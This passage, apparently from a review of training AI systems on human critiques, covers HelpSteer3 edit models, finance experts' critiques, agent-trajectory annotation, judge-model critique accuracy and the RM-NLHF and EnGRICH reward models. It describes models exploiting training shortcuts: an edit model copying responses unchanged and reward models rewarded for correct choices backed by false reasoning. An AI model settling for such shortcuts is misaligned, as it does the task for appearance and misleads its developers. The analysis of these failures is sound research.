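HelpSteer3 also has no direct record of which critiques an editor used, and a model trained on ignored critiques learns that it may ignore critiques too. But editors did write short summaries of their changes. Wang and colleagues asked a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whether each summary addressed the issues in each critique, and removed the critiques that weren't addressed. This left an average of 2.3 critiques per edit. The method depends on editors describing their changes accurately. If an editor fixed a problem without mentioning it, the method would discard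 a valid critique.

### The copying shortcut

To build the edit model, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to produce the human edit from the user's request, the original response and up to three critiques. The trained model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critiques named clear faults. None of the human edits left the response unchanged, so the model wasn't imitating the editors when it did this.

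The researchers suspect the loss function. Supervised fine-tuning scores every token separately, and most tokens in a human edit also appear in the original, so a model can predict most of the target correctly by copying. In these tests the model also always picked the most probable next token, which may have made the copying worse. Suppose a response has 20 sentences and the model gives each one a 10% chance of needing a change. It should leave the whole response unchanged only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$), but if it always picks the likeliest option, it copies all 20 sentences every time.

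The bad edits became part of the solution. For 3,274 responses, the dataset had both a bad edit and a good one, because the contractor had redone some of the early work. Wang and colleagues paired each good edit with the bad one, and also with the unchanged original. They used these pairs to train a reward model $r$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(e^+) - r(e^-)\big)$$

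where $e^+$ is the good edit and $e^-$ is the bad edit or the copy. Reducing the loss makes the reward model score the good edit higher than both alternatives.

The edit model then practised against this reward model. For each set of critiques it wrote four edits, and training compared each one's reward with the average of the other three:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If three real edits score 1 and a copy scores −2, the copy gets an advantage of −3 and each real edit gets +1. Training therefore makes the copy less likely as a whole, no matter how many of its tokens match a good edit. After this stage, the model stopped returning unchanged responses.

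### Separate models for feedback and editing

The feedback model is a second copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, trained to write critiques like the human ones. To improve an answer, the system generates ten critiques, discards any that describe the answer as perfectly helpful, and passes up to three of the rest to the edit model. These steps all run when the user asks a question. This approach is called inference-time scaling because it improves each answer by using more computation.

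Wang and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, all judged by a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval has 805 mostly simple requests, MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions of medium difficulty, and Arena Hard has 500 difficult requests, more than half of them about code. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10. The other two measure win rates against answers from an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval adjusts for length. The table shows how changing parts of the system affected answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA's version of Llama.

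| System | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |
| The same, with no reinforcement learning for the edit model | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| Edit model trained and used without critiques or reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Trained feedback model, with Nemotron editing its own answers | 66.2 | 8.94 | 85.4 |
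| Nemotron critiquing and editing its own answers | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |

The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of the critiques. With critiques, the edit model scored 1.9 points higher on Arena Hard but 3 points lower on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues conclude that specific feedback helps with difficult requests and isn't needed for easy ones. This is plausible, but the 95% confidence intervals on Arena Hard are about 1.5 points either way, so they overlap. The MT-Bench scores add little evidence because the researchers also used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

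When Nemotron critiqued itself, its critiques were four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail. The answers grew from about 2,200 to 3,600 characters but did no better on Arena Hard.

As with ILF, model size mattered a great deal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.3 on Arena Hard. Its score fell to 15.8 with 8-billion-parameter feedback and edit models and rose to 34.0 with 70-billion-parameter ones.

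The critiques carried over to a new model's answers. None of the responses in the dataset came from a Llama model, yet the system raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8. This is encouraging, given Chen and colleagues' doubts about reusing critiques across models. The benchmarks were a weaker test of transfer to new tasks, because HelpSteer3 already covers general questions, science, code and 13 languages besides English, which left hardly any new kinds of request to test. The benchmarks also tested only single replies, not agents.

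Many of the trained feedback model's critiques described an answer's quality without suggesting any improvement, a weakness it learned from its human examples. This left about two useful critiques per answer. To get more, the researchers generated up to 64 critiques and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "improve" and "lack" they contained. Going from 2 useful critiques to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

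The full system wrote eight answers to each request, edited each one using 16 critiques, and had a reward model pick the best result. It scored 91.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 88.5 for picking the best of 16 unedited answers, which used a similar amount of computation. Switching to a newer reward model raised the score to 92.7, the highest on the benchmark as of 5 March 2025, ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. The lead over R1 was well within the margin of error, and the benchmark's makers soon replaced it with a harder version because the best models were scoring above 90%.

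In a small human evaluation, annotators also favored the full system. They compared its answers with Nemotron's original ones on 44 usable prompts, and rated 16 better, 21 about the same and 7 worse. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to give improved answers on the first attempt, as ILF does. They fine-tuned the models on the full system's answers to about 22,000 prompts, without showing them the critiques. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but much of this gain may have come from imitating Nemotron, which wrote the first drafts and already scored 85.0. Nemotron rose to 88.4 when trained on improved versions of its own answers. This is better evidence for the method, although they didn't check how much of the gain came from picking the best of eight answers rather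 than from the critiques.

### What open-ended critiques lose and gain

HelpSteer3 critics judged overall helpfulness, with no fixed list of criteria, so readers can't tell why a critique leaves something out. A critic who writes only about missing code comments may have checked that the code works, or may never have run it. With the airline rubric, by contrast, a reviewer has to answer yes or no on the refund amount. HelpSteer3 critiques also can't be used to calculate how often responses were factually correct, which was possible with the ratings in the first HelpSteer.

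Criteria can be recovered from critiques afterwards, but most of the material is lost. In *RLBFF* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had a language model turn each critique into yes-or-no judgements, such as "code readability: no", and quote the words that supported each one. They then dropped judgements marked as partly met, and kept the rest only if the other critics of the same response had raised a similar point. Of 1.2 million judgements, about 100,000 were left, or roughly one in twelve. The filter was deliberately strict and must have removed many valid points, but the small share left also suggests that people who are free to write about anything often write about different things.

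In return, the critiques cover far more criteria than any fixed list. The remaining judgements used 1,414 different criteria, compared with five attributes in the first HelpSteer, and nobody had to think of them in advance. A critique can also identify the faulty line and explain how to fix it, which is what an editor needs. The two formats can be combined. NVIDIA's annotators also answered several fixed questions, including whether a response contained incorrect information or left out something important, but NVIDIA didn't release those answers publicly.

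Later researchers have mostly used the dataset to train reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a model's critiques with the human ones, while *EnGRICH* (2026) uses the short reasons that annotators gave for their preferences. Human data on this scale may not be worth the money. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models on HelpSteer3's preferences, which never beat model-generated preferences bought with the same budget. They didn't test the critiques or the edits, which take more work to produce and contain more information.

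## What critiques from finance professionals cost and how good they were

Most of HelpSteer3's critics judged general chatbot requests. Specialist work needs critics who know the field, and their time is more expensive. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, three Microsoft researchers, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), tried to use very little of that time. Their method, SME-C (Subject Matter Expert Critique), collects short comments from professionals and has a language model do the rewriting. In the study, 411 finance professionals gave 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 questions about listed companies, such as what T-Mobile US's average profit margin was over the past five years.

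Each professional saw answers from three chatbots side by side and voted for the best on content, format and overall. They then wrote what they liked about their favourite and what would improve it. Results differed by criterion, with one chatbot winning 30.6% of the votes on content but 24.0% on format. The researchers chose these broad criteria, the professionals wrote the critiques, and a language model wrote the revisions. Nobody fine-tuned a model on the results, so the study is evidence about the feedback but not about the effect of training on it.

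### Cheap comments and expensive experts

The professionals received $15 for ten evaluations, or $1.50 each, and took 20 to 30 minutes to complete all ten. Ling and colleagues give "less than 5 minutes" as the time per critique and estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write one reference answer. On those figures, writing a reference answer takes at least 24 times as long as writing a critique.

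That overstates the saving, because the method uses an average of 7.4 critiques per question. Together, these cost about $11 and took professionals 15 to 22 minutes. At the same hourly pay, a written answer would cost $60 to $180, or roughly 5 to 16 times as much. The two-to-four-hour figure is also an estimate, and the researchers didn't compare the revised answers with expert-written ones.

How much critiquing an output saves over writing one depends on the output's length. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators needed almost as much time to critique a summary as to write one, but a business brief is hundreds of words long and takes research to write.

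Asking for reasons can also take much longer than asking for a vote. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge each chatbot response task and about five times as long to explain the judgement aloud. The gap was only 9% for CH-Wang and colleagues, because their annotators had to read a difficult question and two long answers carefully before they could choose.

More specialised experts cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practising lawyers evaluate legal documents written by a language model. It valued their time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large law firms. Scoring one document against a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, worth about $10 at the lower rate and $79 at the higher, while choosing between two documents took 1.92 minutes.

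The lawyers' choices were also more accurate than their rubric scores. The researchers had generated the documents at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. But the better documents were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them. People may choose quickly partly because they take shortcuts, such as picking the longer document.

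### What the professionals wrote

The finance professionals probably took shortcuts too. In the pilot, the three answers to a question totaled about 1,480 words on average, which would take around six minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The professionals finished each evaluation, including comments, in two or three minutes, so most of them must have skimmed. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side layout may have drawn attention to visual features.

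Comments on what to improve averaged 12 words. Of these, 9.5% were blank and another 23.0% had one to five words, which leaves about 2,600 longer comments at roughly $2.20 each. Length is only a rough guide to usefulness, since the airline reviewer's "Refund €300, not €400" has four words and gives exactly the information the agent needs.

The content of the comments is more concerning. The most common requests in the pilot were for better section headers (20% of evaluations), summaries or tables (18%), sources (13%) and shorter answers (6%). These requests would apply to almost any business document and don't require much knowledge of finance. Some comments were more specific. On the T-Mobile question, one professional considered a competing answer less reliable because it used approximate figures, and another wanted data for 2025 or at least a projection. Ling and colleagues had recruited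 people who regularly read or write business briefs, but did not require deep expertise in accounting or valuation. Such people are better placed to judge whether a brief is useful than to find a subtle error in it.

The professionals often disagreed about which answer was best. Only 25 of the 101 pilot questions had a clear favourite, defined as an answer with more than 60% of the votes. If ten or eleven people voted at random among three answers, one answer would pass that threshold 6% to 12% of the time, so some of the 25 would be expected by chance. The agreement is therefore real but limited, and a revision that follows one professional's comments may well displease another.

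### What the comments added to the votes

The language model revised the answers in two ways. In one, it received a digest of the professionals' comments on each question and was told to keep what they had praised and apply every concrete suggestion. In the other, it received only the answers and the vote result. For 50 questions with strong agreement, another 100 professionals then rated the winning original and its two revisions from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which.

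| Version | Mean rating | Questions on which it scored highest | Needed no further improvement, when chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 18 | 42% |
| Revised using comments | 7.33 | 22 | 52% |
| Revised using votes alone | 7.29 | 10 | 41% |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original. That result is somewhat less certain than it looks, because the statistical tests treated the 500 evaluations as independent although each person supplied about five of them. The difference between the two revisions was not significant. Judging from the reported p-value of 0.70, the comments could plausibly have raised scores by about a quarter of a point compared with votes, or lowered them by nearly as much.

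The version guided by votes had hardly any human guidance. The model's instructions were to keep the winning answer's strengths and add industry standards and other best practices from its own knowledge. The votes had mainly determined which answer to revise, and that answer was the same in all three conditions. Most of the improvement may have come from the model's existing knowledge of what makes a good brief. Having the model revise an answer without votes or comments would have settled this, but the study didn't include that test.

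The comments may have helped on some questions. The revision that used them scored highest on 22 questions, and the one that used only votes scored highest on 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. On the T-Mobile question, the original scored 5.7, the revision using votes 7.8 and the revision using comments 8.3. With comments, the model more often added or altered tables and summaries, as the professionals had asked, while with votes alone it more often added material that nobody had requested.

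Ling and colleagues say the votes-only method is better at removing irrelevant text, citing a 1,643-word answer that it cut to 478 words. But both prompts required the model to stay within 20% of the original length, so this cut violated the instructions. The version using comments kept much of the irrelevant text, as its instructions encouraged.

The test may also have made it hard for the comments to show a benefit. A model had condensed them into themes, which loses detail, and they concerned answers that professionals had already picked as the best of three. Comments on weaker answers might help more. The ratings also measured how good the briefs seemed to readers, who did not have to check the figures. Ling and colleagues warn that a revision can introduce false statements, and a reader who skims could easily rate such a revision highly.

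Unlike votes, comments can be used to write a rubric. The professionals' comments produced five criteria: depth, clarity and brevity, structure, summaries and comparison tables, and citations. They also showed that the right length depends on the question, so a fixed word limit would be a poor criterion. The researchers didn't test how well scores on this rubric predict professionals' ratings.

### Whether revision harmed the best answers

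The weakest original answers gained up to 4 points from revision, while those rated 9 to 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Across questions, the correlation between an answer's original rating and its gain was −0.90. Ling and colleagues conclude that unnecessary restructuring made strong answers less specific.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Some originals score very high partly by luck, and a second score will tend to be lower even if the answer hasn't changed. The original's rating also enters the calculation twice, because the gain is the new rating minus the old one. Medical researchers have the same problem when they relate patients' recovery to their initial condition. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke, use this formula:

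$$\mathrm{cor}(x,\, y - x) = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,r - 1}{\sqrt{1 + k - 2\sqrt{k}\,r}}$$

Here $x$ is the rating before, $y$ is the rating after, $r$ is the correlation between them, and $k$ is the variance of $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. If the two ratings are unrelated and equally spread out ($r = 0$, $k = 1$), the result is −0.71, so the reported −0.90 should be compared with −0.71 rather than zero. For unrelated ratings to give −0.90, $k$ must be about 0.23, meaning the revised answers' ratings are about half as spread out as the originals'.

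The published figures allow a rough check of whether this happened. Individual ratings had a variance of 4.37 for the originals and 3.39 for the revisions that used comments. Suppose the revisions were all equally good, so that the 3.39 comes entirely from disagreement between raters, and suppose raters disagreed just as much about the originals. The remaining 0.98 of the originals' variance then comes from real differences in quality. Averaging over ten raters reduces the variance from disagreement to 0.34, so the average ratings have a variance of 1.32 for the originals and 0.34 for the revisions. This makes $k$ about 0.26 and the predicted correlation −0.89, almost exactly the reported figure. Under the same assumptions, originals rated around 9.5 should fall to the revisions' average of 7.3, which matches the reported loss of 2.2 points.

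On this estimate, luck explains about a quarter of the variation in the originals' averages, and therefore about 0.7 of the 2.2 points. The other 1.5 points would be real harm. Revision seems to have brought all the answers to about the same level, which improves weak answers but damages excellent ones. Confirming this would take two sets of ratings of the originals, one to identify the best and another to measure the change. Until then, Ling and colleagues' advice to revise only answers below a quality threshold seems sensible.

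### The cost of judging agents

A trajectory takes much longer to judge than a brief. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with software expertise marked the errors in 148 trajectories of agents that searched the web or fixed software. They recorded each error's step, type and evidence, and described it. Annotating a trajectory took 30 to 40 minutes and paid $12.66. Four rounds of checking brought the total time to nearly two hours per trajectory. Trajectories had 5.7 errors on average, so each described error cost about $2.20 before checking, about as much as one of the longer comments on a brief.

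The checkers in Deshpande and colleagues' project changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of steps, but accepting someone else's label is easier than finding the same error independently. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused an agent's failure. Two students working separately chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on which steps contained errors was 0.538, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *TRAJDEBUG* kept an error only if all three annotators had marked it and given evidence, which avoids false criticism but must discard some real errors.

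### How often machine-written critiques were right

Human critiques of agents are slow to produce, so developers often have a judge model write critiques instead. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of such critiques for *Counsel*, a public dataset. They ran agents on τ-bench's retail tasks and on data-science coding tasks, and had judge models look for an error at each step. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then checked 1,131 critiques of 225 trajectories.

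| Judge model | Critiques | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | No error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Only about half of the critiques were fully correct. A quarter identified a faulty step but explained the fault badly. Those explanations would affect any method that trains on the text of a critique, but not a reward based only on whether the step was wrong. More reasoning helped a great deal, as the two rows for GPT-OSS-120B show. Qwen3's critiques were right slightly more often than those from GPT-OSS-120B with high effort, but they caught far fewer errors, with 148 fully correct critiques against 250.

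These figures leave out errors the judges missed, because the annotators checked only the steps a judge had flagged. The judges also had a harder task than the annotators, who could see how each trajectory ended. All the judges were open-weight models from 2025, so the best current models would probably do better.

The annotators agreed well with each other, at 0.78 on a similar scale, though only 15 trajectories had more than one annotator. Judging a critique seems easier than finding an error from scratch, but it isn't much faster. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators needed about 20 minutes for a retail trajectory and 30 for a coding one. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique of even a short philosophical argument. A judge model therefore saves little human time if people have to check everything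 it writes.

Some checking may still be worthwhile. In a small experiment on the retail tasks, Pisupati and colleagues gave 20 checked critiques as examples to a judge that could ask an agent to retry a step once. The agent's results improved significantly when all 20 critiques were fully correct, but not when some or all were flawed. Showing the examples directly to the agent brought no significant improvement either. The gain was small, and the examples came from the same retail environment as the test tasks.

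## EnGRICH, a reward model that extends human critiques to data without them

People can't check every critique that a model writes, so some researchers use a limited number of human critiques to train generative reward models to write better ones. Such a model reads a request and two answers, critiques both, and picks the better answer. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding every choice that matches a known preference, regardless of what the critique says.

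### Right choices for bad reasons

With only two answers to choose from, a model that guesses is right half the time. Each lucky guess earns the full reward, so training reinforces the critique that preceded it, even if the critique is false. This is much less of a problem in maths, because faulty working rarely leads to the correct number.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer3 in which a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human verdict favoured response B, and the critique made four points: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, while B didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the four points, while o3-mini's covered none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and the heading that promised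 fewer than 100 characters, but didn't count the characters in either response.

Rewarding only right choices can make this worse. In *R-Align* (2026), this training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%. But the share of its right choices that rested on bad reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, so the share of all choices that were both right and well reasoned fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

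### Rewarding similarity to human critiques

In January 2026, researchers at Alibaba proposed a remedy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF). The model earns 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if its critique is similar enough to the human one. GPT-5-mini measures the similarity by listing the decisive arguments in each critique and counting how many appear in both.

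This measurement depends on the human critiques. The researchers labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini agreed with these labels in 86% of cases when it could compare the model-written critiques with the human ones, but in only 49% when it could not.

A similar test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the models' critiques with human ones, found that 26% of Gemini's own correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were based on flawed critiques. These figures are probably too high because people who critique the same response often raise different points. A model can make a valid criticism that the human critic left out, and this test would count it as flawed.

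Most preference datasets contain no critiques. Giving the bonus on half of the data and the plain reward on the other half did worse than giving no bonus at all, which the researchers blame on inconsistent rewards. They therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus from the request, the two answers and the model's critique. In the main experiment, 36,255 comparisons had human critiques and MetaRM supplied the bonus for about 128,000 others. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without any bonus. (The paper prints 64.8% as the first average, but the seven scores it lists come to 63.4%.)

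MetaRM's output is a single number, so it doesn't show which arguments a critique missed.

### How EnGRICH works

*EnGRICH*, released in October 2026, replaces that number with a list of specific points. Its training data contain 60,000 comparisons, all with a known preference. Of these, 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 and have human critiques. The other 48,000 have none, and cover general requests, maths, code, safety, instruction following and creative writing. Training has five steps:

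1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large Alibaba model, turns each human critique into a short list of key points. Each point is a checkable claim about one of the two answers.
2. A model called the rubric generator learns to write such a list from the request and the two answers alone. Because it doesn't need a human critique, it can also write lists for the other 48,000 comparisons.
3. A model called the verifier learns to check a critique against a list and mark each point as matched, missing or wrong. Qwen3.7-Max provides the correct marks for this training.
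4. The reward model writes eight critiques of each comparison, each ending in a choice, and the verifier marks them against a list from the rubric generator.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the reward model according to its choices and the marks. The rubric generator also continues to learn, while the verifier stays fixed.

If a critique matches $m$ points, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

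$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the reward model compares the airline agent's original attempt, A, with the reviewer's revision, B. The rubric generator lists five points: A refunds €100 too much, A never mentions the deadline, B refunds the right amount, B gives the deadline, and B checks the fare rules. The reward model's critique covers both refunds and B's deadline, omits A's failure to mention the deadline, and contains the false claim that B never checked the rules. With $m = 3$, $u = 1$ and $e = 1$, the score is $6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67$. If the critique had omitted the rules, the score would have been $6/8 = 0.75$. A false claim lowers the score more than an omission does because it both adds an error and leaves the point uncovered.

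The full reward is $1 + 0.5q$ for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, so this critique earns 1.33 if the model picks B and nothing if it picks A. Giving the bonus only for right choices prevents a model from collecting reward for plausible criticism while choosing the worse answer. The RM-NLHF experiments also support this condition. Wrong choices there almost always came with flawed critiques, and giving the bonus regardless of the choice lowered the average from 63.4% to 62.8%.

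The critique score is most useful when all eight attempts choose correctly, because rewarding only the choice would give them equal rewards and the model would learn nothing. Adding the score makes the better critiques more likely and the worse ones less likely. Lucky guesses can still be reinforced. If four of the eight attempts are wrong, the average reward is at most 0.75, so a correct choice with a worthless critique, which gets a reward of 1, still becomes more likely. Wang, Liu and colleagues' method is stricter because it multiplies the two rewards, so a correct choice with no matching reasons gets nothing.

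When all eight attempts are wrong, the reward model gets one chance to revise. It sees one of its critiques with the key points and marks, but not the correct choice. If the revision reaches the correct choice, it replaces the failed attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce that revision without seeing the key points. This is close to Song and colleagues' form of self-distillation.

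The rubric generator needs its own reward, since nobody has written a correct list for most of the data. On comparisons without critiques, it writes four lists, and a good list should give higher scores to critiques that led to right choices than to those that led to wrong ones. For each such pair of critiques, with a difference in score of $\Delta$, the list earns

$$-\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

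A list that puts the better critique ahead by 0.5 earns $-0.47$, and one that puts it behind by 0.5 earns $-0.97$. On the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, the lists from step 1 add rankings, including some between critiques that led to the same choice. The reward on the other 48,000 is cruder because it measures whether a list separates right choices from wrong ones, which a list might do even if some of its claims are untrue.

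### Results on seven benchmarks

The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) and Gemma3-12B (12 billion). The table shows each model's scores, as percentages, before training, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct choices on the same 60,000 comparisons, and after EnGRICH.

| Benchmark | Content | Qwen3-4B, before | Choices only | EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B, before | Choices only | EnGRICH |
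|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | General, code, science, multilingual | 72.07 | 75.16 | 77.06 | 71.29 | 75.78 | 77.71 |
| RewardBench 2 | Facts, focus, maths, instructions, safety | 52.34 | 62.28 | 65.42 | 44.14 | 55.61 | 59.85 |
| RM-Bench | Chat, code, maths, safety | 69.88 | 73.81 | 75.12 | 65.84 | 72.56 | 74.66 |
| SCAN-HPD | Writing, role play, knowledge, code, maths, reasoning | 75.72 | 74.60 | 77.48 | 76.04 | 75.24 | 78.27 |
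| HREF | Instruction following | 52.12 | 56.22 | 62.60 | 57.75 | 64.27 | 66.91 |
| LitBench | Stories | 62.76 | 63.33 | 65.69 | 67.04 | 66.67 | 69.58 |
| WQ-LMArena | General writing | 55.49 | 56.10 | 61.15 | 59.62 | 61.92 | 65.24 |
| Average | | 62.91 | 65.93 | 69.22 | 63.10 | 67.44 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH beat the choices-only reward in all 14 comparisons, by about 3 points on average. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance. SCAN-HPD, for example, has only 626 usable comparisons, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

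The researchers also tried the simplest use of the human critiques, training the reward model to imitate them and the accompanying choices. This lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 62.91 to 61.41. Its HelpSteer3 score barely changed, but its scores fell by 6 points on RewardBench 2 and almost 5 on RM-Bench. Gemma3-12B's average rose from 63.10 to 65.20. This was still lower than with the choices-only reward, but imitation used only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques. Imitation gives every word of a critique equal weight, so a small model may learn the style of human critics without learning how they find mistakes.

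The earlier remedies did little better than the choices-only reward in these tests. RM-NLHF averaged 66.25 with Qwen3-4B and 67.21 with Gemma3-12B, the latter slightly below the choices-only result. Wang, Liu and colleagues' method averaged 65.86 and 66.60, but it could use only a fifth of the data because it requires human critiques.

### Which parts made the difference

The researchers removed one part of EnGRICH at a time. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks:

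| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |
| No revision when all eight attempts fail | 68.26 | 69.29 |
| Key points used only on the 12,000 critiqued comparisons | 67.19 | 67.36 |
| No reward for the critique's score | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| Rubric generator fixed after step 2 | 66.24 | 66.68 |
| Choices only | 65.93 | 67.44 |

Freezing the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques caused the largest loss. With Gemma3-12B, this version did worse than the choices-only reward, even though it had key points for all 60,000 comparisons. Almost all of the loss was outside HelpSteer3. Qwen3-4B's HelpSteer3 score stayed at about 77, while its RewardBench 2 score fell from 65.42 to 58.90. The criteria the generator learned from human critiques worked well on similar data but didn't carry over to other data by themselves. They became useful there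 only after the generator was also trained on the new comparisons, using the known preferences to identify which lists worked.

The reward for the critique's score also improved the critiques. GPT-5.5 compared them with human critiques of the same HelpSteer3 answers and counted a correct choice as poorly supported if the model's critique shared too few decisive arguments with the human one. Adding the reward cut the share of poorly supported choices from 34% to 28% for Qwen3-4B and from 26% to 17% for Gemma3-12B. On a stricter measure that includes minor points, overlap with the human critiques rose from about 15% to only 18–19%.

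In another experiment, the researchers kept all 60,000 preferences and gave the system 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. More human critiques improved the benchmark scores, the reward model's critiques and the accuracy of the key points, and even the smaller sets helped. The verifier hardly improved, and the researchers suggest that an untrained base model might work in its place. The human critiques seem to have mainly taught the system what to look for.

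### Whether the benchmarks were new domains

None of the seven benchmarks clearly tests a new domain. The HelpSteer3 test uses held-out comparisons from the dataset that supplied the critiques. The training mixture covers all the subjects in RM-Bench and HREF and most of those in RewardBench 2. WQ-LMArena comes from a different source than the training data but tests writing, which the mixture also includes. Role play in SCAN-HPD may come closest to a new subject, but the results don't separate it from the rest. Every benchmark also involves choosing between answers, as in training.

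The LitBench test uses new stories from a familiar domain. It consists of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as the standard, and 6,000 of the training comparisons came from its companion training set. According to *LitBench* (2025), both sets come from the same Reddit forum, but the training stories were posted before 2023 and the test stories later.

The overlap doesn't explain EnGRICH's lead over the choices-only reward, since both used the same comparisons. LitBench offers some of the best evidence that critiques can help on data that nobody critiqued. Training with the choices-only reward on all the data, including the 6,000 story comparisons, changed the LitBench score by only $+0.6$ points for Qwen3-4B and $-0.4$ for Gemma3-12B. EnGRICH raised it by 2.9 and 2.5 points, although its human critiques were about chatbot responses. These results show that criteria can carry over from critiqued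 to uncritiqued data when developers have preferences for both. They don't show whether the reward model would do better in a field for which it had no preferences.

### Policies trained with the reward model

A better reward model is useful mainly if it trains better policies. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model, for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 requests. It wrote eight answers to each request, and a Gemma3-12B reward model ranked them in a tournament that eliminated an answer after two losses. The top answer earned 1, the bottom one 0, and the others values in between. The runs differed only in the reward model used.

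| Benchmark | Before training | Choices only | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.84 | 83.73 | 84.10 | 87.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 39.63 | 40.54 | 40.43 | 42.80 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.24 | 19.19 | 19.74 | 21.43 |

The IFEval result is the most convincing because a program can check whether a reply follows the benchmark's instructions, such as a minimum length. The policy trained with EnGRICH followed them more often than before training, while the other two policies followed them slightly less often. Judge models score the other two benchmarks, so some of those gains could reflect preferences that the models share. RM-NLHF has almost no advantage over the choices-only reward in the table. But in the RM-NLHF paper, which used different models, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of direct comparisons with the choices-only policy and lost 39%. All of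 these tests used single replies, so they give no direct evidence about agents.

### How much of the signal came from people

People wrote the 12,000 critiques, but models did everything that turned them into rewards. Qwen3.7-Max decided which parts of a critique became key points and supplied the marks that trained the verifier. The lists drawn from human critiques were used to train the rubric generator, but never to score the reward model directly. The reward depended on a list the generator had written, even for the 12,000 comparisons that people had critiqued. The reward model wrote the revisions.

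An error in the first step could therefore spread to all 60,000 comparisons. For example, if Qwen3.7-Max tended to drop points about tone, the rubric generator would learn to leave them out, and critiques would earn no extra reward for mentioning tone. GPT-5.5's checks of the finished critiques might not reveal this, because they also relied on a model to extract the points from human critiques. The benchmark scores are safer evidence because they measure the reward model's choices against existing labels.

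The first step is also the easiest for people to check. Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 split HelpSteer3 critiques into separate reasons, then read 93 of the results and found them faithful to the originals. This suggests the general approach is sound, although their model and prompt were different from EnGRICH's.

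## Learning from users' edits and replies

Paid annotators wrote the human critiques behind EnGRICH. People also correct AI systems while using them, by rewriting a draft email or complaining about an answer, and developers can collect these corrections from their logs at very little cost. However, nobody sorts them by criterion. An edit shows what the user wanted but not why, a reply may mention only one of several faults, and many unhappy users give no feedback.

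### One edit, three training signals

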